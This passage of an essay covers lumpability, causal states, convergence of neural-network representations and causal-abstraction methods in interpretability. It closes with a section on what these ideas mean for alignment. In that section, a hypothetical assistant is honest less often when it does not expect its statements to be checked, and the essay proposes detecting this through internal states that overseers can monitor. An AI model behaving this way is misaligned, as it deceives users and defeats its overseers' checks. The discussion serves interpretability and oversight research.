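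Two agents with the same senses and reward can also need different partitions if their available actions differ. Suppose the agent rewarded for a majority has a lever that puts molecule 3 on the left. With two molecules on the left, pulling the lever creates a majority only if molecule 3 is on the right. The agent therefore needs both the count and the position of molecule 3, which makes eight classes instead of five.

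Some methods in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, build these ideas into training. A bisimulation loss pushes a network to give two situations similar internal states when they bring similar rewards and lead to similar next situations. A Markov-abstraction loss pushes the network towards an internal state from which the next can be predicted without information from earlier ones.

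An agent that satisfied a bisimulation loss perfectly would have found a lumpable partition, and a second agent with the same rewards, actions and view of the system would have found the same one. This is the most direct route from training to lumpability, but the partition depends on the reward. If the reward never varied, a single block would satisfy the loss. A Markov loss alone doesn't determine a partition, since the single block and the full microstate both satisfy it. To show that two such agents had converged on a partition, one would have to check that both merge the same situations and that the merged states predict their own future, as similar internal states would not be enough evidence.

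These examples also assume that the agent sees the whole system. An agent that sees the system more coarsely can need a more complicated memory. For example, an agent that sees only the majority gauge has to infer the count from past readings, and the gauge has infinitely many causal states.

### What trained networks represent

Adam Shai, who pointed Wentworth to computational mechanics in 2021, later looked for its constructions inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In 2024, he and his colleagues trained transformers to predict the next symbol from a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain that an observer sees only through the symbols it emits. Using only a linear formula, they could read the belief states of an ideal observer from the network's *residual stream*, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer.

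Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied a hidden process with several independent parts. They ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs at each step into one of 432 symbols. Nothing in the data indicated that the symbols had parts. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, so joint beliefs about all five vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Separate beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions, for a total of ten.

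Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the network's activations. After training it took 11, close to the ten for separate beliefs and far from the 135 that joint beliefs would have needed at the same threshold. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions also represented the processes separately. The directions for different processes were nearly at right angles, so the network represented each of the five processes in its own subspace.

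Keeping separate beliefs about independent processes loses no information. The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, and a false symbol misleads about all five processes, so beliefs about the processes become correlated and keeping them separate loses information. The networks still reached about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps at every noise level. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded and recovered the lost information. This suggests a bias toward separate variables, even where a joint description predicts better.

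Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, two older types of network, partly showed the same tendency. Linear formulas recovered all five processes from every network tested. The spread of the activations was closer to the prediction for separate beliefs, though the match was less clear in the larger recurrent networks and in the LSTMs.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to parts that influence each other. In its main experiment, two simulated agents take turns, and each one's output is the other's input. By the end of training, a linear formula could recover the beliefs about each agent from the network, accounting for at least 99.2% of their variance (R² ≥ 0.992). A good fit alone doesn't show that the network uses these beliefs.

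The interventions are more convincing. The researchers replaced the network's beliefs about one agent with beliefs taken from a different sequence, and left the rest of the residual stream unchanged. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those of an ideal observer with the altered beliefs. The network therefore uses these beliefs to make predictions in this system. The same intervention didn't work well in some other systems.

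They also trained networks on a version of the game Telephone with two to five agents. With five agents, it would have taken 124 components to account for 95% of the variance in joint beliefs, but the trained networks used about 11.

In another experiment, they hid one agent's outputs from the network. An ideal observer who sees both agents can keep separate beliefs in eight dimensions. Hiding either agent's outputs entangles the beliefs and raises the requirement to about 22. Networks that saw both agents needed 16 dimensions on average, more than the ideal observer. Hiding outputs raised that average to 27, with an increase in all ten comparisons. As with the majority gauge, the required state was more complicated when the observer saw less.

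These results show a network learning a lumpable partition, but of histories rather than microstates. The partition keeps everything the observations reveal about the future, and the belief states determine which block a history belongs to. The experiments don't show a network selecting a coarser partition from the many available, as someone does when describing a gas by its density.

Two further papers qualify the comparison with an ideal observer. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, showed that the attention mechanism, which lets a transformer combine information from earlier symbols, changes how the transformer updates beliefs. The learned geometry therefore differs from the ideal one in ways that depend on the architecture. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common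 causes* (2026) adds that knowing which states an ideal predictor needs isn't enough to predict how a network will treat sequences outside its training data. Two networks could agree on all their training data and still group new situations differently.

In *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a physics experiment that is closer to ordinary macrovariables. They start with quantities that a scientist wants to predict and look for *closure variables*, the extra quantities needed so that the current values of the whole set are enough to predict its future. This is the same task as refining a seed, but with continuous variables and approximate closure. They find the extra variables with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. In a second stage, they learn a stochastic equation of motion for the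 whole set.

In the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, where every spin interacts equally with every other, the current magnetisation is enough to predict how the magnetisation will evolve. The Ising model on a square grid needs more variables, because an up spin surrounded by down spins is much more likely to flip than one inside a block of up spins, so two patterns with equal magnetisation can have different futures. For this model, Chen and colleagues tracked the magnetisation and the fraction of neighbouring pairs whose spins differ, and used the autoencoder to add two more variables.

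The resulting four-variable model worked well. Near the temperature at which the magnet loses its order, physicists describe how quantities change with the size of the system by numbers called critical exponents. Although the method simulated patches of only 16 by 16 spins, it reproduced these for larger grids:

| Exponent | Learned model | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| β/ν, for the magnetisation | 0.129 | 0.125 |
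| γ/ν, for the response to a magnetic field | 1.670 | 1.75 |
| ν, for the range of correlations | 0.97 | 1 |

This is good evidence that a learner can find an approximately closed description where the obvious variable isn't closed, but weaker evidence that different learners would converge on the same one. Chen and colleagues chose the number of extra variables by hand, and they trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the spins, leaving closure to the second stage. Any invertible transformation of the two extra variables would give an equally good description, so a second network could match these forecasts with different variables.

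### One canonical model, under ideal conditions

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) presents the strongest theoretical case for convergence. It examines how far a simulated world for testing an AI agent can be simplified without the agent being able to detect any difference. To the agent, a world is an *interface*: the available actions, the possible outcomes, and the probabilities of outcomes given each sequence of actions. Many different mechanisms can produce the same interface.

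The *epsilon-transducer* extends the epsilon-machine to agents that act. It puts two histories of actions and outcomes in the same state if they give the same probabilities for future outcomes under every future course of action. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri proved that merging the bisimilar states of any world model whose state contains only information from the past yields the epsilon-transducer. The result covers every accurate model that an agent could compute in real time.

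The reason is easiest to see for a model that computes its state from the history. If the state predicts as well as the history does, two histories that lead to the same state must support the same predictions. Each model state therefore lies inside one state of the epsilon-transducer, and merging the model states that support the same predictions gives exactly the epsilon-transducer. An agent that starts with a theory of atoms and one that starts with a theory of fluids will reach the same states after this merging, provided that both theories give the right probabilities.

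Merging bisimilar states is a form of lumping, so this is convergence on a lumpable partition in the full sense. For the same interface, the partition is unique up to the names of the states. The requirement of complete prediction acts as the seed that selects it.

Two agents in the same world can have different epsilon-transducers if their interfaces differ, for example because one has an infrared camera or an extra lever. The theorem is also limited to perfect prediction. A good but imperfect predictor may merge states that the epsilon-transducer keeps separate, and, as with approximate lumpability, there may be several equally good ways to merge them.

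The epsilon-transducer isn't always the smallest model either. For the majority gauge on four molecules, it has infinitely many causal states, but a model with only five states, one for each count, also simulates the gauge correctly. However, someone who sees only the gauge can't always tell which of those five states the gas is in.

Models can become smaller still if states are allowed to have negative "probabilities". Suppose a model has hidden states a, b, c and d, and for every sequence of outcomes, the probabilities from a and b add up to the same total as those from c and d. The predictions from all four states can differ, so bisimulation merges none of them. But d's predictions equal those of a plus those of b minus those of c, so one can delete d, add its probability to both a and b, and subtract it from c. The model's predictions stay correct, but c's "probability" may become negative.

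Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri call models of this kind generalised transducers and show that one can always reduce them to the minimum size. The cost is that nobody can simulate their hidden states step by step or say what a negative probability of being in one of them means. Different aims therefore call for different models:

| Aim | Suitable model | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A small simulation with ordinary probabilities | A hidden-state model with bisimilar states merged | May not be the smallest, and no general method for finding the smallest is known |
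| The smallest model of any kind | Generalised transducer | Negative probabilities make it opaque |
| Finding out what an agent could learn | Epsilon-transducer | Can need many more states, even infinitely many |
| Tracing an outcome back to its causes | A model that also runs backwards | Only some models can do this |

No single model is best for every purpose, and real training doesn't reward accuracy alone. When a network has limited capacity, training may favour compact coordinates over readable ones. Two of the five processes in the experiment by Shai and colleagues had compact generalised descriptions, and the transformer recovered their geometry too. Two learners could therefore pass through the same causal states and store them in coordinates that people would find hard to interpret.

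A network can also divide the same information into parts in more than one way. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents interacting, whatever actually produced it. Finding such a division is therefore evidence of natural parts only if the parts are unusually simple. The researchers leave open which division a transformer favours when several would work. This question is central to the natural abstraction hypothesis because a person who wants to find "tree" in a network needs to know more than that its full state contains all the relevant information.

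### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Work on large networks instead studies convergence by comparing what different networks have learned, without a theory of what they should learn. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. They propose that this happens because the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

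One way to test this is to show pictures to an image network and their captions to a language network. For each picture, researchers list the ten others that the image network represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption with the language network, then measure how much the two lists overlap. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of representations at once. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to.

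Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Networks with more dimensions score higher on many global measures even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours networks with more layers. Gröger et al. corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions many times, repeating the search for the best match each time, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced by chance.

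Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA, a common global measure of similarity, and the language network's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap in lists of neighbours stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

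*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in response that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the global measures depend on exact distances or similar quantities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure links all the pictures into a single network with the smallest possible total link length, does the same for the captions, and counts the links the two networks share.

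On the same 204 pairs, this overlap was always above chance, generally rose with capability, and correlated with the neighbour measure at 0.968. The researchers then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. At a setting where a 10% difference in length removes about 60% of a link's weight, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to less than 6%, and the rise with capability became weaker. The pattern was similar for networks trained on video and text. So the convergence extends beyond close neighbours, but it is much more about which items are related than about how far apart they are.

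The theory of causal states specifies which histories belong together but not how far apart a network should store them, so two networks that disagree about distances could still share a partition. Agreement about neighbours doesn't show that they share one, though. For example, two networks could arrange a thousand shades of grey along the same line from black to white, and so agree on every neighbour, while one treats the darkest 300 as a category and the other the darkest 500. Comparing their distances or neighbours would not reveal this difference.

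These tests also use collections of separate items with no transitions between states, so they can't show whether a system's current category can be used to predict its future category. They support the universality hypothesis by providing evidence that learners form similar representations, but not that learners converge on a lumpable partition.

### Whether human concepts are among them

Many of the variables that people use in physics are lumpable or nearly so, but that doesn't show that people learned them for that reason. An interest rate is an ordinary concept that isn't lumpable. People never try to predict everything they see. They attend to what they need, remember little of it, and can take only the actions a human body allows, so a human concept is more like the partition for a particular reward than like an epsilon-transducer.

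A machine that predicted everything would still have the information behind many human concepts. If a variable can be read off the machine's observations, as the number of molecules on the left can be from a film of the gas, then the machine's causal state determines the best possible forecast of that variable's whole future, whether or not the variable is lumpable. But the same is true of every parity, so this doesn't mean that the machine has a separate concept of the count. The translation theorem for natural latents has a similar limit, since the other agent's latent may contain much more than one's own.

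Brain recordings could provide more direct evidence. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats images, text and brain activity as different projections of one underlying reality. It derives from the Platonic hypothesis that larger models should match brain activity better than smaller ones, models trained on many tasks better than those trained on few, and models that combine several kinds of input better than models with only one. Confirming all three predictions would be evidence that people and machines represent the world in related ways, but it would not identify the boundaries of anyone's concepts.

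A test of the lumpability argument would need a system whose lumpable partitions are known in advance. Researchers could show films of a model gas to people and to several kinds of network, give them different tasks and noisy views of the molecules, and then find out which arrangements each learner treats as equivalent. If most of them merged arrangements with the same count and ignored the parities across many tasks, that would support the second, third and fourth premises together. If each learner merged only what its own task allowed, the reward would explain which arrangements it merged.

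## What lumpable descriptions could offer interpretability and alignment

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes and what its internal activity means. Lumpability could help them look for closed variables in the world the network models. For example, it could give researchers studying a network trained on films of a gas a reason to look for a representation of the number of molecules on the left. They could also look for closed variables in the network's own computation by grouping its internal states so that the current group is enough to predict the next.

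A variable can be closed in the system being modelled or in the network's internal state without being closed in both. For example, a network might re-estimate the number of molecules in a gas from each frame and carry nothing forward, in which case the count is closed in the gas but not in the network. A closed internal variable may also be uninformative about the content being processed. A network that tracks its position in a document has such a variable, but it contains no information about the document's subject.

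### Grouping a network's internal states

Suppose a network reads a string of random zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is a multiple of four. Its microstate is the full list of its internal activations. A search for closed groups could go as follows:

1. Choose a seed, in this case the network's answer, yes or no.
2. Record the internal states on many strings and group them by the seed.
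3. Measure closure. Internal states rarely repeat exactly, so one can't simply tabulate what follows each of them. One can instead train two predictors of the next group, one that sees the full internal state and one that sees only the current group. If the first does better, split the groups along the differences it relies on, and measure again.
4. Run the same measurements on random groupings of the same size, and the whole search on an untrained network.
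5. Intervene. Swapping in a different internal state from the same group should leave the odds for later groups unchanged. Swapping in a state from another group should change them as the small transition table predicts.

For a network that counts perfectly, the groups depend on the remainder when the number of ones is divided by four:

| Remainders in each group | Closure error | Bits the full state adds to a forecast |
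|---|---|---|
| {0}, {1, 2, 3} | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| {0}, {1, 2}, {3} | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| {0}, {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 | 0 |

The measure in bits is a better guide during the search because it falls at each split, while the closure error doesn't change until the last one. The random groupings in step 4 are a weak control, as they were for the Hopfield networks. A stricter control would preserve the seed by shuffling states only among groups that share an answer.

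The procedure needs a process that takes in new information between steps. When a network computes a single answer, its layers receive no further input, so the activations at any layer already determine the answer. Grouping activations by the answer they lead to therefore gives a closure error of zero in any network, but doesn't explain how the network computes that answer. Erik Jenner (2023) calls this grouping the black-box abstraction in *Research agenda*. The problem doesn't arise when a network reads a document, writes a long answer or acts in an environment, because new words or random choices come in at each step.

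*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) is probably the published work closest to this procedure. It trained a simple recurrent network on sequences with a known pattern and found clusters of internal states that recurred whenever the pattern did. Moving the network's state to the centre of a chosen cluster at particular moments made it predict the letter L where it would have predicted E. With this intervention, the network predicted a new sequence more accurately than a control. Training also created more states that distinguished the contexts in which a symbol appeared, much as refining a seed would. But a cluster that recurs need not be closed, so closure would have to be measured separately. Ehrlich and colleagues swapped belief states between sequences and had a more precise prediction of what each swap should do, though they were not looking for a coarser grouping.

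### Abstractions that preserve a computation's structure

Jenner, who also co-wrote the critique *Natural Abstractions*, gives a general account of what such groupings are. A computation has a set of memory states and a rule s that carries out one step. An abstraction is a function f that sends each memory state m to an abstract state, and it needs a rule t of its own such that

f(s(m)) = t(f(m))

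for every m. One can take a step and then abstract, or abstract and then take a step, with the same result. This is lumpability for a system with no randomness, where each block leads to exactly one next block. His earlier post *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* covers random systems too, and there the condition becomes Kemeny and Snell's.

*Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, the post in which he first proposed the idea, has an example with balls drawn from an urn. Someone who tracks only the number of blue balls drawn multiplied by the number of red can't predict the next product. A product of 4 could come from four blue balls and one red, in which case the next draw makes it 5 or 8, or from two of each, in which case the next draw makes it 6.

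As with lumpability, the full computation and a single abstract state always pass the consistency test. Jenner therefore asks for the smallest abstraction that still predicts the aspects of the output we care about, which amounts to choosing a seed. There is a unique smallest abstraction, as there is for a seed, but if consistency must be exact, it will often be the full computation.

One of his examples shows how a closed variable can still be informative about an algorithm. In a circuit that combines many true-or-false inputs using only AND gates, the variable is whether all the values still to be used are true. It never changes as the circuit runs, however the gates are arranged, but a NOT gate somewhere would make it flip for some inputs. The variable always equals the circuit's final output, so it is the same partition as the black box, but it can be computed from the current values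 without running the rest of the circuit. What an abstraction explains therefore depends on how simply it can be computed from the state, which closure doesn't measure.

Jenner lists this among the gaps in his framework, along with leaky abstractions and abstract steps that correspond to many concrete ones. A commenter thought leaks were the main problem, and estimated only a 20% chance that a safety result requiring exact consistency would be useful. Jenner still considered the exact case a reasonable place to start. He also suggested testing methods on transformers that the tool Tracr compiles from known programs. A good method should recover the program's variables from the network.

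### Watching a system and intervening on it

A partition can be exactly lumpable while a system runs undisturbed but stop being lumpable when someone acts on the system. The four-state chain is lumpable with blocks A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}, and a system in A moves to B with probability 0.1. Someone could act on this chain by pressing a button that moves the system from state 1 to state 3 just before the next step and does nothing in the other states.

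| State in block A | Chance of being in B next, undisturbed | Chance of being in B next, button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No amount of watching the blocks of the undisturbed system would reveal this difference. A description that also covers the button must separate states 1 and 2. It must then separate 3 and 4, because state 3 can lead to 1 but not to 2, and state 4 can lead to 2 but not to 1. Adding this one action therefore rules out every nontrivial coarse description that keeps A and B apart. Accordingly, Jenner's version for agents requires the abstraction to be consistent under every available action.

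Lumpability covers one kind of intervention, in which someone places the system in a chosen microstate and then leaves it alone. If they choose a microstate of A, the chance of reaching B is 0.1 whichever one they choose. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses a similar requirement, the abstract invariance condition, under which two detailed values may share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. Total cholesterol violates this condition because one of its two components raises the rate of heart disease and the other lowers it.

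For such cases, they propose treating a high-level intervention as a random choice among the detailed ones. In their example, two companies sell the same two cheap insurance plans in different proportions. One plan pays 90% of claims and the other 10%, so a cheap plan pays 74% of claims on average if it comes from the first company and 26% if it comes from the second. The high-level description still makes sense, but its predictions become wrong if an intervention changes the mixture, for example by steering customers towards one plan.

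Interventions can also put a system into states that it never reaches on its own. Suppose a network stores a bit that controls its answers, and copies that bit into a second one after every step. Normally, the copy predicts its own future and the answers as well as anything could. But setting the copy by hand changes no answer, and the next step overwrites it. Grouping states by the copy isn't lumpable over all four combinations of the two bits, but the two combinations where the bits differ occur only when someone intervenes. Rosas and colleagues therefore limit the causal reading of their closure results to fully observed systems, where the measured probabilities still hold under intervention.

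Neural networks are unusually good subjects for testing lumpability. As Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, the low-level model is perfectly known. Researchers can read and overwrite any activation, but they can't do the same with every molecule in a gas.

### Whether a network has one causal explanation

*Causal abstraction* is the theory of when interventions on a detailed model match interventions on a simpler one. In interpretability, the detailed model is a network and the simpler one is an algorithm it might be using. A typical test is to run the network on two inputs, replace part of its activity on the first with the corresponding activity from the second, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's after the same replacement. For example, 27 + 64 requires carrying a one and 18 + 11 doesn't. If a network has an internal variable for the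 carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

The test needs an *alignment map*, a function that translates the network's activations into coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any map is allowed, then under mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. The paper also found maps that scored 100% on a grammatical task in untrained language models with random weights, and it cites a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that many different algorithms can align with the same network. Similarly, a search for closed groups can find structure that training didn't put there if the grouping is flexible enough, so it needs an untrained network as a control.

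More encouragingly, they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed. The map's complexity may therefore be better evidence than the score, though they see no principled way to weigh one against the other.

Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that no competent language model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. Suppose a model had an extra neuron that recorded the subject's gender but affected nothing downstream. Activity along a direction halfway between that neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number would differ between masculine and feminine subjects, and changing it would change the verb. Swapping this activity between sentences would therefore make the model appear to follow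 the rule. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can combine two such directions whenever the network's states are well enough separated, and they found a working example in a real model, Pythia-1B.

They found the same thing for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which a benchmark had proposed as a plausible part of the model's computation. Their map picked out a plane with two coordinates, and swapping only the first coordinate between sums changed the answers as expected. The researchers then moved the model's state to points across this plane. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other, so the map had joined two separate directions. For a genuine feature, the agreement of a verb with its subject in number, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produced its own output. The researchers also deleted both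 dimensions of the carry plane. This lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model evidently adds without much help from this feature, but networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the researchers call this strong evidence rather than proof.

Measuring closure wouldn't have exposed the false rule either. A subject's gender doesn't change within a sentence, so a network's record of it can be perfectly closed and still have no effect on the verb. The swaps in step 5 would have passed as well. The survey of the whole plane revealed the problem with the carry, and the deletion supported that finding. A search for closed groups should include both checks.

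There may also be no single explanation. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar and Magliacane (2025) described GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on two toy tasks, more accurately by using different simple algorithms for different inputs than by using one for all of them. Their explanation became less faithful as they tried to cover more inputs. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

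*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly addresses this lack of uniqueness. A good explanation suits its users' goals and should carry over to new versions of the task. If an agent really solves a puzzle about faces by a certain method, the same method should produce sensible behaviour when shapes and arrows replace the faces. An alignment map that exploits accidents of the training examples will often fail this test. Even so, two groups of researchers with different goals could arrive at different explanations that both pass.

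Narrowing the choice of variables in advance would also help. Sutter and colleagues (2025) describe the hypothesis that networks encode information in individual neurons. Researchers disagree about how far this is true, since many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. If it holds widely, researchers could build their groups from the activity of individual neurons instead of arbitrary directions. This would exclude most of the problematic maps, but it wouldn't show that the resulting groups are closed.

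### Whether shared concepts make alignment easier

If different AI systems all learn the same closed variable, people could use it to give instructions that keep their meaning when a new system replaces the old one. For example, someone can tell a system to keep the pressure in a boiler below a limit without mentioning any molecules. Because the pressure is a closed variable, the arrangement of the molecules makes no difference to whether the limit will hold.

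The stability depends on what the system can do. A capable AI system will find new ways to act on the world, and each one, like the button in the four-state chain, can separate states that used to behave alike. An instruction stated in terms of a closed variable could lose its guarantee just as the system becomes powerful enough for the guarantee to matter. Researchers would have to check closure again whenever a system gained new abilities.

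The concepts people care about most are also probably not closed. Whether someone comes to harm tomorrow depends on much more than whether anyone was harmed today. In *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, Farzulla (2026) uses strong lumpability to decide when a coarse model of institutions is closed, and states that the model tracks types of institution, not the welfare or moral status of the people in them. The model also doesn't show whether a surviving institution is legitimate. Two institutions with the same prospects of survival could share a block even if one governs by consent and the other by force.

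A concept that isn't closed can still be part of a closed description, since refining a seed keeps all of the seed's distinctions. Suppose an assistant's statements are honest 99% of the time in conversations where it expects someone to check them, and 70% of the time in others. Honesty isn't closed, because two internal states that both follow an honest statement can differ by 0.29 in the chance that the next one is honest. Refining the seed "honest or not" would add the assistant's expectation of being checked, which its overseers would want to find. This may be the most promising use of the procedure for alignment. It needs reliable labels for honest statements, but it doesn't require honesty to be natural or the assistant to share anyone's concept of it. In a real model, however, the refinement might keep adding distinctions until the description was no longer coarse.

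Sharing the closed description wouldn't settle what counts as honest, either. Two minds could agree on every block and its dynamics but disagree about which blocks count as harm and which as inconvenience, since even 41 blocks can be divided into two categories in about 1.1 trillion ways. People would still have to convey which blocks belong in which category, by examples or in some other way, although a shared set of blocks would probably make that easier than starting from neurons or atoms.

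Critics of the convergence hypotheses doubt that AI systems will keep sharing human concepts. Today's networks arrive at similar concepts because they learn from photographs, text and code that people made, about things at the scale of human life. A system trained mostly on quantum simulations or protein structures might learn very different ones. On this view, the agreement between humans and AI systems results from current training data, which developers could change, and does not guarantee that more capable systems will share our concepts.

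The best reply is that alignment may not need such a guarantee. Human values mostly concern people, animals and objects at the human scale, and any system that acts among them has to predict them. Lumpability gives this reply some support, because the dynamics determine which descriptions are closed, regardless of who collected the training data. But many descriptions are closed, and the training data may well determine which ones a system learns. The critics seem right that developers should test for shared concepts after each major change in training instead of assuming them.

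A further objection is that understanding a concept is different from caring about it. A system with a perfect grasp of harm could use it to cause harm more efficiently. Convergence doesn't answer this, since it concerns what systems represent and not what they pursue. But a shared concept can give overseers something to train towards and to monitor. Jenner suggests checking whether a network handles a new input by the same mechanism as before, which requires even less because nobody has to understand the mechanism. If a group of internal states had always predicted the group that followed and suddenly stopped doing so, overseers would have a reason to look more closely, even if they didn't know what the group meant.
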